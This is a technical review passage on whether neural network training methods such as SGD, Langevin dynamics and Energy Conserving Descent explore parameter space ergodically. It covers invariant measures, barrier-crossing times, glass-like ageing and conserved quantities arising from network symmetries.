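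Sun and colleagues studied a loss with one weight and two minima, where L₀ is below the true minimum and the loss rises steeply enough far away. They proved that if the minima stay a fixed distance apart, the expected time to reach the lower one grows at most logarithmically with the height of the barrier between them. For SGD, this time grows exponentially. But with only one weight, every path between the minima crosses the barrier, so a run doesn't have to search for the way across. The result therefore gives little indication of how long it takes to find a narrow passage in many dimensions, which was the difficulty with the box.

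Symmetry hinders mixing in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) traces Energy Conserving Descent's poor results on transformers to attention, the part of the network that compares pieces of text through inner products between two sets of vectors. Rotating both sets together leaves the inner products unchanged. The Hamiltonian has the same symmetry, so the motion conserves angular momenta and covers only part of the energy surface. Random rotations of the momentum p can change these angular momenta, but kinetic energy then goes into rotations that do not lower the loss. Silverstein and colleagues broke the symmetry by adding random, untrained offsets to some of the vectors. In a language model with 124 million weights, this made Energy Conserving Descent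 competitive with SOAP, a stronger optimizer that needs more memory.

With a fixed loss, the discrete update preserves phase-space volume exactly, apart from rounding errors. But each new minibatch changes the loss, and therefore the energy, so the method rescales p to restore E. De Luca and Silverstein acknowledge that this rescaling slightly alters the invariant distribution. They expect the effect to be small and cite the two-basin test as support, but that test did not use minibatches.

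### Results on benchmarks

De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein compared their 2023 version to SGD with momentum and to two adaptive methods, Adam and AdamW. The scores below are averages over two to ten runs, and most are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Energy Conserving Descent | SGD | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 82.57 | 82.50 | 79.01 | 78.71 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 66.44 | 64.83 | 61.67 | 59.84 |
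| ImageNet images (fine-tuning) | 70.49 | 70.49 | 70.48 | 70.48 |
| ogbn-arxiv graph | 71.55 | 71.81 | 72.37 | 72.41 |
| ogbn-proteins graph | 74.67 | 65.79 | 77.42 | 77.44 |
| Eight language tasks (fine-tuning) | 83.26 | 83.19 | 83.43 | 83.54 |
| Average | 74.83 | 73.10 | 74.06 | 73.74 |

Energy Conserving Descent has the best average because it does reasonably well on every task, but it is clearly ahead only on Tiny ImageNet. Most of its lead over SGD comes from one task, ogbn-proteins. The tasks measure accuracy, not whether the trained weights follow ρ.

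One experiment also suggests that sampling the lowest losses does not give the best generalization. On CIFAR-100, training loss kept falling as the exponent a rose to 4, but test accuracy stopped improving at a = 2.5. When De Luca and colleagues averaged the weights over the later part of each run, a = 1 gave the best accuracy, although it concentrates the distribution least.

In *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference*, De Luca, Nachman and colleagues (2025) used a version in which the weights move at constant speed, so that the preference for low loss comes entirely from the size of the momentum sphere. They hoped to make results depend less on the initial weights. Their networks estimated likelihood ratios between two sets of particle collisions, which physicists use to correct simulations. On data from electron–positron collisions, the mean absolute error was 1.48 × 10⁻³,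 against 2.59 × 10⁻³ for Adam after a search over 100 settings. On simulated proton collisions, with 100 initializations for each of six loss variants, the new method had the lower error in every comparison. The smallest gap was 0.401 against 0.402, and the largest was 0.407 against 0.432. The method also stores two numbers per weight, compared with three for Adam.

These gains are weak evidence of mixing. The runs used no bounces, and the mixing time could not be calculated in advance. The rule for choosing *a* assumes a fairly direct path from the initial weights to the low-loss region and just enough steps to cover it, which leaves little time to explore the energy surface. On the electron–positron data, the error also varied about as much between networks (standard deviation 0.29 × 10⁻³) as with the tuned version of Adam (0.27 × 10⁻³).

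### Langevin methods

Langevin methods keep the friction and balance it with random kicks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the minibatch version of Langevin training, adds independent Gaussian noise to each step of SGD:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L_B(θₖ) + √(2ητ) Rₖ,

where Rₖ contains one standard normal random number per weight and τ is the temperature of the target Gibbs distribution. The added noise reaches every direction, including symmetry orbits, so no direction stays frozen.

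Minibatch noise, which makes SGD hard to analyse, is still present in SGLD, but Leimkuhler, Matthews and Vlaar (2019), in *Partitioned Integrators for Thermodynamic Parameterization of Neural Networks*, explain why it matters less at small learning rates. Its variance per step is about η²C/S, while that of the added noise is 2ητ, so their ratio is proportional to η. SGLD therefore gets its known distribution by keeping η small enough for the added noise to dominate. Dividing the learning rate by 100 cuts the ratio by a factor of 100, but a run then needs 100 times as many steps to cover the same training time. Reaching the Gibbs distribution exactly requires letting η fall gradually to zero, so in practice people accept a small bias in return for faster sampling.

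A version with momentum follows

dθ = p dt,  dp = −(∇L + γp) dt + √(2γτ) dW,

and has the long-run density exp(−(L + ½|p|²)/τ) with respect to phase-space volume. Integrating over p multiplies the density by the same constant at every θ, which leaves the Gibbs distribution for the weights. In Energy Conserving Descent, by contrast, the integral over p is the source of the whole preference for low loss.

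Under mild conditions, the Gibbs distribution is the only invariant distribution of these idealized processes, so they are ergodic, but this does not establish how quickly they mix in a neural network. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), convergence proofs for networks still mostly rely on special inequalities for the Gibbs distribution or on special cases such as lazy training, in which the weights barely leave their initial values. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) contains proofs of the latter kind for shallow and deep networks. These proofs concern the training loss, and a run can reach a low loss near its starting point without exploring the rest of parameter space. *The mixing time of Mean-Field Gibbs-Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) reports that, for a related family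 of processes, a second local minimum is enough to make the mixing time exponentially long. Leimkuhler and colleagues consider full exploration of a large network's parameter space implausible and recommend sampling near good solutions instead.

### Langevin dynamics on a surface

Langevin methods also work when the weights must stay on a surface. In *Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics*, Leimkuhler, Vlaar and colleagues (2021) constrain the weights in this way to keep weight matrices orthogonal or to limit the size of each weight. To keep a weight w between −r and r, they add an auxiliary variable ξ and require w² + ξ² = r², which places (w, ξ) on a circle. After each noisy gradient step, the method projects the result back onto the surface.

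Without momentum, the long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−L/τ) times surface area. With momentum, it is proportional to exp(−H/τ) times the Liouville measure of the surface's phase space, where every momentum is tangent to the surface.

The choice of surface affects what "equal volume" means. If the loss does not depend on w, the pair (w, ξ) is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. The weight spends two thirds of its time in the outer half of its range, where |w| exceeds r/2, because the circle runs almost parallel to the ξ axis near w = ±r. A uniform distribution over the allowed weights would put it there half the time.

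Leimkuhler and colleagues show that the version without momentum converges exponentially if the curvature of the surface and the curvature of the loss satisfy a joint condition. In flat space, the condition requires a convex loss, a requirement they acknowledge is too strong. The condition cannot hold on the circles, because a circle has no intrinsic curvature and no smooth loss can curve upward all the way around it. The method can still converge in that case, but the theorem gives no rate. They expect exponential convergence with momentum too, but leave the proof to future work.

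Their experiments mostly test the constraints. On a small problem with two interleaved spirals, combining constraints with added noise gave 91.7% test accuracy, compared with 81% for SGD. In most of the main experiments they set τ to zero, so those runs did not sample a Gibbs distribution.

### Poisson SGD

Yoshida, Nakakita and Imaizumi (2024), in *Effect of Random Learning Rate*, obtain a known distribution without adding Gaussian noise. In their method, Poisson SGD, the weights travel in a direction v of unit length, and the learning rate is the distance to the next turn. The probability of a turn per unit of distance is

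β max(∇L_B · v, 0) + 1/ε,

where β is an inverse temperature and ε limits the average step. The weights therefore turn sooner when the minibatch loss is rising and travel farther when it is level or falling. At a turn, v bounces off the minibatch gradient as a ball bounces off a wall.

The target density is

exp(−βL) × (βM + 1/ε + c_d β|∇L|),

where M is the largest possible gradient on any example and c_d depends only on the number of weights. This is a Gibbs distribution with an extra factor that slightly favors steep places, an effect that fades as ε goes to zero.

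The proof goes through a related process, the bouncy particle sampler, which uses the full gradient and sometimes picks a completely new direction. Yoshida and colleagues prove that this sampler converges exponentially to the target density. They then show that after K steps the distribution of Poisson SGD is within

4√d Kε + Wκᴷ

of the target. Here W is the diameter of the parameter space, which has to be bounded, and κ is an unknown number below 1. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The result needs no assumption about the shape of the minibatch noise.

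However, the bound is of little use for long runs. The average step is at most ε, so in K steps the weights move at most √d Kε on average, a quarter of the first term. If the first term is below 4% of W, the weights have moved less than 1% of W. A run this short cannot match a spread-out distribution from every starting point, so the second term must be large. To make the whole bound vanish, Yoshida and colleagues assume without proof that κᴷ still goes to zero as the steps get shorter. The secure result is therefore the convergence of the bouncy particle sampler. Poisson SGD also needs more computation per step than plain SGD, because drawing a learning rate requires information about the gradient along the path ahead, not only at the current point.

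## The long-run distribution of SGD and the time needed to reach it

With a constant learning rate and independently drawn minibatches, plain SGD is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for its next point depend only on the current one. Any long-run distribution it has must follow from these steps, because SGD was not designed to sample a particular distribution. Such a chain may have one invariant measure or many, and even if it has only one, reaching it may take far more steps than any training run.

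At least one invariant measure exists if the loss rises steeply enough far from the origin to keep the weights in a bounded region. This follows from averaging the distribution of the weights over the first k steps. Applying one more step to this average replaces its first term with a new last term, which changes the probability of any region by at most 1/k. As k grows, the average therefore gets close to distributions that a step leaves unchanged. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) proves a similar result for the continuous approximation of SGD, even if most directions have no noise.

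### Conditions for a single invariant measure

Uniqueness takes more. A standard way to prove it is the Doeblin condition, which requires a number ε > 0 and a fixed distribution ν such that

P(θ, A) ≥ ε ν(A) for every point θ and every region A.

At each step, wherever the chain is, it then has a chance ε of jumping to a random draw from ν. After such a jump, its starting point no longer matters. After k steps, the starting point can change any probability by at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 steps.

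Noise with a probability density helps meet this condition, because steps from two nearby points then land in overlapping regions. Gaussian noise is the easiest case, since one step can reach any region from anywhere. Galatolo and Chrétien (2026), in *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems on R^d*, model SGD as gradient descent with Gaussian noise. They show that this model has a unique invariant measure with a density if the gradient pulls the weights back whenever they are far from the origin. *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains* (2023) shows that SGD is ergodic for strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, if part of the noise has a density.

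Minibatch noise has no density, because each step has only finitely many possible outcomes. Two slightly different starting points generally lead to sets of outcomes with no point in common, so no single ν can satisfy the Doeblin condition for every θ. Shirokoff and Zaleski (2024) point out in *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* that plain SGD generally fails the condition for this reason, whereas variants with added noise can meet it.

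The continuous approximation replaces minibatches with smooth noise, which removes only part of the difficulty. Barbieri and colleagues note that, with n training examples, the covariance of the gradient noise has rank at most n − 1. A network with a million weights trained on 50,000 examples therefore has at least 950,000 independent directions without noise at any given point.

The gradient can carry noise into some of these directions. In a two-dimensional quadratic bowl, noise along a single diagonal spreads over the whole plane if the two curvatures differ, because the gradient shrinks the two coordinates at different rates. If the noise points exactly along one axis of the bowl, the other coordinate decays to zero, so the long-run distribution is still unique but lies on a line. Barbieri and colleagues get a unique long-run distribution for general losses only by adding Gaussian noise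 to every step, and their proof gives no rate of convergence.

Another argument for uniqueness does not require a density. Suppose the step for every minibatch brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Two runs that use the same minibatches then converge to each other, so the invariant measure is unique. This theorem, due to Hutchinson, applies to SGD with a small learning rate when the loss on each example is strongly convex.

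Neural network losses are not convex, and the argument fails if there is even one direction in which the distance between two points does not shrink. *Description of the Training Process of Neural Networks via Ergodic Theorem* proposes averaging log ‖I − η∇²L‖ along a run and taking a negative average as a sign of convergence. This diagnostic has a similar limitation, because the norm is at least 1 wherever the curvature in any direction is zero or negative. The average therefore cannot become negative in a network with flat directions.

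For networks that interpolate their data, SGD can have infinitely many invariant measures. If the loss on every example has zero gradient at some point, no minibatch moves the weights away from it, so that point has its own invariant measure, as every minimum does in gradient descent without noise. With squared error and more weights than are needed to fit the data, there is usually a continuum of such points, and where SGD stops depends on the initial weights and the random choice of minibatches.

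Weight decay or random errors in the labels can keep the noise from disappearing at the minimum, although it may still vanish along some directions, such as those of a symmetry. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the weights never quite reach a minimum without noise, because the loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit.

### An invariant measure with zero volume

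Even a unique invariant measure need not resemble a Gibbs distribution. Take a network with a single weight x and two training examples, whose losses are ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². Their average has its minimum at x = 0. If SGD picks one example at random at each step and η = 2/3, the two possible steps are

x → x/3 + 2/3 and x → x/3 − 2/3.

Both steps divide the distance between any two points by three, so the invariant measure is unique. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. The first step takes it to the interval from 1/3 to 1 or the one from −1 to −1/3. From then on, x never comes within 1/3 of the minimum of the average loss. Each later step empties the middle third of each remaining interval. After k steps, x lies in one of 2ᵏ intervals, each with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and their total length is 2(2/3)ᵏ. After ten steps, they cover only 1.7% of the original range. In the limit they shrink to the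 Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but zero length.

This process is ergodic, and the time average of any continuous function converges to the same value from every starting point. But its long-run distribution has no density, so any rule that assigns probability according to volume and loss is wrong. The continuous approximation predicts a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1/3. The actual distribution has a variance of 1/2 and assigns no probability to the region around zero, where the bell curve peaks.

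The example also shows that the effect of SGD's starting point can become hard to detect without ever disappearing. Consider two runs that start at different points x₀ and y₀ between −1 and 1. After k steps, any possible position of the first run minus any possible position of the second equals (x₀ − y₀)/3ᵏ plus a multiple of 4/3ᵏ. This is never zero, because x₀ and y₀ are different and at most 2 apart. The two runs therefore never share a possible position, although their distributions soon look identical at any fixed resolution. With perfect precision, one could always tell from the final weight where the run began.

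Such gaps probably matter little in practice, because real training has an enormous number of minibatches, which should make any gaps too fine to notice. At η = 1/2 the two intervals just touch, and the long-run distribution is uniform between −1 and 1. At smaller learning rates the intervals overlap, although Erdős showed that for some of these rates the distribution is still concentrated on a set of zero length. The Cantor set matters mainly for proofs that assume the long-run distribution has a density.

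### Two wells and noise of limited strength

Limited noise can also change SGD's large-scale behavior. Shirokoff and Zaleski study the loss F(x) = ¼(1 − x²)², which has two equally deep wells at −1 and 1 and a barrier of height ¼ between them. The two training examples have losses F + λx and F − λx, so each step is a gradient step on F plus a shift of size ηλ to the left or right.

To leave a well, x has to climb the side of the barrier, where the steepest slope is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. If λ is smaller than that, the gradient at the steepest point pushes x back harder than the kick pushes it forward, so x can never get past that point, even if every kick points out of the well. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it strengthens the push and the kick equally, unless the steps become large enough to jump over the steep part.

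For λ below this threshold, there are exactly two invariant measures, one in each well. For λ above it, there is only one, but convergence becomes very slow near the threshold. The continuous approximation always gives a single distribution,

ρ(x) ∝ exp(−(2/(ηλ²)) (F + (η/4)F′²)),

where the second bracket is the effective loss that finite steps produce. It predicts that every run will eventually spend half its time in each well. With noise below the threshold, a run instead spends all its remaining time in one well. The approximation goes wrong because it replaces the two possible kicks with Gaussian noise of the same variance, which occasionally produces a kick of any size. A finite set of minibatches always has a largest possible kick at any given point.

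In another of their examples, SGD permanently leaves the best solution. The loss has its global minimum at 0, which is also the flattest minimum, and two poorer minima at ±1.35. The barriers out of the middle well are about 0.69 high with a maximum slope of 1.47, while those out of the outer wells are only about 0.41 high but have a maximum slope of 1.85. Kicks of strength between 1.47 and 1.85 can therefore carry x out of the middle well but not back in. With noise this limited, escape depends on a barrier's slope, not on its height as it would under a thermal law. Even a run that starts at the global minimum ends up in an outer well with probability 1 and stays there. The continuous approximation instead puts nearly all the probability around the global minimum.

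These results come from a theorem for losses that are sums of functions of one weight each. For such losses, SGD has at most as many invariant measures as the average loss has local minima, and it converges to a mixture of them in proportions that depend on the starting distribution. Neural networks do not have losses of this form, because their weights multiply one another. The theorem also assumes that the losses on individual training examples share no stationary point, which rules out interpolation. The results show that minibatch noise does not guarantee a single long-run distribution, but not how often real networks have several.

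### Which minima SGD favors at small learning rates

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, describe the invariant measures of SGD for a much wider class of losses, in the limit of small learning rates. They assume the following:

- The loss goes to infinity far from the origin, its gradient changes at a limited rate, and its critical points (where the gradient is zero) form a finite number of connected pieces.
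- The noise averages zero, has some strength in every direction at every point, and has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian.
- Far from the origin, the gradient is large compared with the noise.
- SGD can get from any piece to any other at a finite cost, in a sense explained below.

The noise does not need a density, and if there are several invariant measures, the results hold for all of them. The example of two wells with weak kicks violates the last assumption, because SGD cannot cross between the wells. A network with more weights than training examples violates the second assumption, because minibatch noise then cannot move the weights in every direction.

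The method comes from the theory of large deviations, which estimates the probabilities of rare events. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian, with variance σ² in each direction. The cost of a path θ(t) is then

S = ∫ ‖dθ/dt + ∇L‖²/(2σ²) dt,

and SGD stays close to that path with a probability of about exp(−S/η). Moving downhill along the gradient flow costs nothing. The cheapest way to climb is to follow the same route in reverse, with dθ/dt = ∇L. The integrand then equals 2‖∇L‖²/σ², which is 2/σ² times the rate at which the loss rises. Climbing by ΔL therefore costs 2ΔL/σ².

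These costs determine an energy for each connected piece of critical points. Suppose we choose one move out of each piece except i, so that following the moves from any piece eventually leads to i. The energy Eᵢ is the smallest total cost of such a set of moves. If there are only two minima, the energy of each is the cost of reaching it from the other. A minimum thus has a low energy if it is easy to enter and hard to leave.

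Azizian and colleagues prove four results for small η:

1. The long-run probability of being near piece i is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η), up to a small error in the exponent.
2. For every piece made up of saddle points or maxima, there is a piece made up of minima that SGD visits exponentially more often.
3. SGD spends all but a fraction of about exp(−c/η) of its time near critical points, where c is a positive constant.
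4. It also spends all but an exponentially small fraction of its time near the piece or pieces with the lowest energy.

If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, Eᵢ = 2Lᵢ/σ², where Lᵢ is the loss on piece i. To leading order, the pieces then have the same relative probabilities as under a Gibbs distribution with temperature ησ²/2.

Basin width doesn't appear in this formula. A volume advantage of 2¹⁰⁰, as in the earlier example of a wide basin, adds about 69 to the logarithm of a basin's relative probability at any learning rate. A difference in energy adds an amount proportional to 1/η, so it dominates as η goes to zero with the number of weights fixed. In a large network at a practical learning rate, the volume term could easily be larger. If two minima have equal energy, the theorem does not determine which one SGD favors. It therefore neither supports nor refutes the volume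 hypothesis for networks in which many solutions reach the same loss.

The global minimum need not have the lowest energy when the strength of the noise varies from place to place. Suppose the global minimum lies in a well with a barrier of height 1 and noise of variance 2, while a neighbouring shallower well has a barrier of height 0.8 and noise of variance 1. The effective barrier to leaving a well is twice its height divided by the noise variance, which is 2 × 1/2 = 1 for the deep well and 2 × 0.8/1 = 1.6 for the shallow one. The shallow well therefore has the lower energy, by 0.6. At η = 0.1, SGD would spend about exp(0.6/0.1) ≈ 400 times as long there as at the global minimum.

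Azizian and colleagues also consider noise whose variance is proportional to both the loss and the curvature, a pattern based on experiments with deep networks. With one weight and curvature h, the energy barrier to leaving a minimum is then (2/(σ²h)) ln(L_barrier/L_min). Making the minimum ten times flatter multiplies this barrier by ten, while lowering its loss enough to raise L_barrier/L_min from 10 to 100 only doubles it. Flatness therefore matters more than depth. SGD stays longer in flat minima because the noise there is weaker, not because of their volume. As L_min goes to zero, the energy barrier grows without limit, which is consistent with SGD being unable to leave a point where it interpolates.

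As an illustration, they ran SGD 1,000 times on the Himmelblau function, a standard two-variable test problem with nine critical points, four of which are minima. Each run took 20,000 steps at η = 0.01, and they plotted the observed distribution with the predicted one. All four minima have zero loss, so the plot is better evidence that SGD gathers near minima than that it prefers some minima in the predicted proportions.

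### Exponential crossing times

The exponential law for crossing barriers follows from the same costs. A climb that costs 2ΔL/σ² succeeds with a probability of about exp(−2ΔL/(ησ²)) per attempt, so the typical wait in one dimension scales as

exp(2ΔL/(ησ²)).

For a barrier of ΔL = 0.1 and noise with σ² = 1, this factor is about 7 at η = 0.1 and about 5 × 10⁸ at η = 0.01. The formula omits a prefactor that changes much more slowly with η, and it is only a rough guide when the exponent is as small as 2, as it is at η = 0.1. But at η = 0.01, the wait exceeds the length of most training runs. Doubling the batch size also lengthens the wait, because it halves σ² and so squares the factor, which at η = 0.01 increases from 5 × 10⁸ to more than 10¹⁷.

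For a loss with many basins, *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average number of steps needed to reach a global minimum lies between exp((E − ε)/η) and exp((E + ε)/η), where ε can be arbitrarily small if the step size η is small enough. The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract the weights strongly enough. E depends on the starting point and reflects the hardest trap to escape among those the run is likely enough to fall into on its way.

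They tested this on a function of two variables with three valleys. Runs started in the middle valley, with the global minimum on one side and a trap deeper than the middle valley on the other. Some runs crossed straight to the global minimum, while others fell into the trap first and had to climb out. The theory predicts that the depth of the trap sets the average time to reach the global minimum, even though a direct route exists. In 500 runs at each of several learning rates, the logarithm of the average time grew linearly with 1/η. A line with the predicted slope fitted the data with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best-fitting line. The times also formed two clusters, which roughly matched the two routes. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical run when a minority of runs get trapped for a very long time.

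If every local minimum is also a global one, E is zero, and the time grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. Some theorems show that this holds for networks with enough surplus weights. But such a network has many global minima, and the theorem of Azizian and colleagues concerns the time to reach any one of them. To sample them all in the right proportions, SGD would also have to move between them, and barriers could still make that exponentially slow.

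Barbieri and colleagues bound the time needed to leave a basin without assuming noise in every direction. The weights first gather around nearby minima, and the noise later carries them out. The lower bound on the average exit time is proportional to S/η. The upper bound is exponential in S/η and requires noise in only one direction. With one weight, all other constants equal to 1 and S/η = 100, the bounds are 100 and about 5 × 10⁴³ units of training time. These bounds show that SGD eventually escapes under these conditions, but not whether it does so within a realistic run.

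### Waiting times for small targets

Galatolo and Chrétien relate the average time SGD takes to hit a small ball A in parameter space to the invariant measure μ. With the learning rate fixed, this time approaches 1/μ(A) as the ball shrinks around a point, provided that the noise has a smooth density, the loss keeps the weights from escaping, and the invariant measure is unique. This happens because a run's position becomes nearly independent of where it started long before it hits a very small ball, so each point it visits is like an independent draw that lands in A with probability μ(A).

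The time SGD takes to reach a target has an exponential distribution, so the chance of waiting more than t times the average is exp(−t). If the target has probability 10⁻⁶, SGD takes a million steps on average, and about 5% of runs take more than three million.

These times are impractically long when the parameter space has many dimensions. Halving the radius of a small ball in d dimensions divides its probability by about 2ᵈ and multiplies the waiting time by the same factor. With only 100 weights, that factor is about 10³⁰. Even if SGD is ergodic, it cannot visit all the small regions of a network's parameter space in proportion to their probability in any feasible training time. At best, it can sample a few overall properties of the weights correctly.

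For large targets, the formula 1/μ(A) can greatly underestimate the waiting time. In a loss with two identical wells, each well holds half the probability, so the formula predicts a wait of two steps to reach the right-hand well. If the barrier between them is 0.1 high, with σ² = 1 and η = 0.01, a run that starts in the left-hand well needs on the order of 5 × 10⁸ steps. The theorem avoids this case by shrinking the target until hitting it takes longer than crossing any barrier, and by drawing the starting point from the invariant measure. Real training starts from the initialization, so its waiting times also depend on how long the effect of that starting point lasts. Galatolo and Chrétien point out that in some slowly mixing systems, even the time to hit a small target is much longer than 1/μ(A).

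### What a decaying learning rate does

All these results assume a constant learning rate, but practitioners usually lower it during training. In the classical version of SGD, the learning rate ηₖ at step k falls to zero slowly enough for the sum of the ηₖ to be infinite, but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. Under standard conditions, the weights then converge to a connected component of the set of critical points. Azizian and colleagues (2024) note that the process is then no longer ergodic, and that where it ends depends on the initialization.

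The formula for crossing times suggests why. The chance of crossing a given barrier at step k is roughly exp(−c/ηₖ), with c = 2ΔL/σ². Since e⁻ˣ is less than 2/x², the expected number of crossings over the whole run is at most about (2/c²) Σηₖ², which is finite. Under any schedule of this classical kind, SGD therefore eventually stops crossing each barrier, and the weights remain in whichever basin they occupy.

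SGD could keep crossing the barrier if the learning rate fell much more slowly. With ηₖ = 0.2/ln k, the chance of crossing the barrier in the earlier example is about 1/k per step, so the expected number of crossings grows without limit. Simulated annealing, an optimization method that imitates slow cooling, relies on the same principle. But this schedule needs about 5 × 10⁸ steps to bring the learning rate down to 0.01, the same number needed to cross the barrier at that learning rate.

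In practice, the learning rate often drops within a few thousand steps. In N steps, SGD can typically cross barriers up to a height of about (ησ²/2) ln N. For 100,000 steps and σ² = 1, that is about 0.58 at η = 0.1 and 0.058 at η = 0.01. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, the weights can no longer cross barriers with heights between these two values. They settle lower in their current basin, so the loss falls, but SGD stops exploring other basins. How often runs end in each basin then depends on the earlier, higher learning rate, or on the initialization if SGD did not have time to cross the barriers even at that rate. The final weights are therefore not a sample from the invariant measure at the final learning rate.

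### Early comparisons with glasses

This kind of freezing also occurs in glass, which forms when a liquid cools so fast that its molecules stop rearranging before they reach equilibrium. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, asked whether networks behave the same way during training. They trained four kinds of network, from a small convolutional one with about 60,000 weights to an 18-layer ResNet with about 20 million, on handwritten digits and small photographs. They kept the learning rate constant and in most cases continued training long after the networks classified every training example correctly.

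They mainly measured the average squared distance that the weights move between a waiting time t_w and a later time t_w + t. In equilibrium, this distance depends only on t, but in a glass it also depends on t_w, because an older sample takes longer to move the same distance. This is called ageing.

The networks went through three stages. In the first, the loss hardly changed, and the movement of the weights did not depend on t_w. In the second, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the weights showed ageing. In the third, once the training loss was close to zero, ageing stopped, and the weights diffused near the bottom of the loss at a steady pace.

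Baity-Jesi and colleagues argued that networks with surplus weights slow down in the middle stage because more and more directions become flat as the loss falls, not because of large barriers. They compared the networks with the p-spin model, a standard theoretical model of a glass. After sudden cooling, this model also slows down without crossing barriers, but it gets stuck far above its lowest energy and would need an exponentially long time to get lower. The networks with surplus weights reached almost zero loss within an ordinary run. Networks with too few weights to fit their data behaved much more like typical glasses.

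This is reasonable evidence that SGD can reach a low loss without crossing large barriers, but much weaker evidence about exploration after that. Steady diffusion means only that the weights' movement no longer depends on how long training has run, and the same would be true of a particle wandering around one room of a large house. Slow diffusion along flat valleys could also leave most of the low-loss region unvisited.

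Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, later compared neural networks in more detail with glasses formed by particles. They trained about 10,000 small networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, many of them for more than a hundred processor hours. They measured how the weights move under Langevin training rather than SGD, because they considered the noise in SGD too different from thermal noise.

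In a typical glass, neighbouring particles trap each other in cages, and the time needed to rearrange grows without limit as the temperature falls towards a critical value above zero. Kerr Winter and Janssen found neither effect in the networks, but they found ageing at low temperatures and large differences in how far individual weights moved. So even with simple thermal noise, a network can stay out of equilibrium for a long time without caging.

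They also used SGD to measure the losses that networks of different sizes reach. Networks with enough weights to fit every example did not always fit them all, even after 7,000 passes through the data and then a short period of noiseless gradient descent. Whether they reached nearly zero loss depended strongly on their initial weights and the path training took.

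## Quantities that training conserves because of continuous symmetries

Two uncoupled oscillators are not ergodic because each keeps its own energy. Similarly, although gradient flow lowers the loss, symmetries of the network keep some other functions of the weights at their initial values throughout training. If the noise is strong enough to cross a barrier, the barrier merely delays exploration, whereas gradient flow can never change these conserved quantities.

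### From a symmetry to a conserved quantity

Suppose that a transformation ψ(s, θ) moves the weights smoothly as s increases from zero, without changing the loss. Let χ(θ) be the direction in which the weights start to move at s = 0. Because L(ψ(s, θ)) does not depend on s, its derivative is zero:

∇L(θ) · χ(θ) = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to χ at every point. If the symmetry comes from the architecture, it leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so each minibatch gradient is also perpendicular to χ. Gradient noise then has no component along χ.

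Now suppose that χ is itself the gradient of some function h. Under gradient flow,

dh/dt = ∇h · dθ/dt = −χ · ∇L = 0,

so h keeps its initial value.

This resembles Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each continuous symmetry of a mechanical system. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call h a Noether charge for this reason and show that minibatch noise makes h drift. However, Noether's theorem applies to systems whose equations of motion follow from a Lagrangian, a function that usually equals kinetic minus potential energy. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, point out that the equations of gradient flow do not follow from a Lagrangian, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

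The condition that χ is a gradient is a real restriction. It holds, at least locally, exactly when χ is closed:

∂χᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂χⱼ/∂θᵢ for all i and j.

For a rotation of the plane, χ = (−y, x). The derivative of the first component with respect to y is −1, and that of the second with respect to x is 1. These differ, so no function has χ as its gradient. A conservation law can still exist if χ multiplied by some function of position is locally the gradient of a function. For example, if the loss depends only on the distance from the origin, gradient flow moves straight in or out and conserves the angle, whose gradient is χ/(x² + y²).

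Swapping two hidden units also leaves the loss unchanged, but a swap is discrete and has no direction χ, so it produces no conserved quantity of this kind.

### Rescaling, scaling and matrix factorization

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights w and its bias b by eˢ, its output grows by the same factor. Dividing its outgoing weights a by eˢ cancels the change. At s = 0 this gives χ = (w, b, −a), which is the gradient of ½(|w|² + b² − |a|²). Each hidden ReLU unit therefore has a conserved quantity,

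|w|² + b² − |a|².

Many networks contain normalization layers, which shift and scale signals to a standard mean and spread. Multiplying all the weights that feed a normalized unit by the same factor therefore does not change the output. For these weights χ = θ, which is the gradient of ½|θ|², so |θ| stays constant and the weights move on a sphere.

Classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns a score for each class into a probability. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the sum of the weights from any one feature to all the classes stays constant during training.

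A larger family of symmetries appears when two matrices U and V, each with r columns, affect the output only through the product UVᵀ. For any invertible matrix S, replacing U with US and V with V(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. Setting S = exp(sA) for an r × r matrix A gives

χ = (UA, −VAᵀ).

This field is closed exactly when A is symmetric, and it is then the gradient of ½ tr[(UᵀU − VᵀV)A]. Since this trace stays constant for every symmetric A, so does the whole matrix

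UᵀU − VᵀV.

The simplest case is a linear network with two layers, whose weight matrices affect the output only through their product. The same is true of the query and key matrices in the attention layers of transformers, and of the value and output matrices. It is also true of the matrices trained in low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large model by training two small matrices and adding their product to a fixed matrix.

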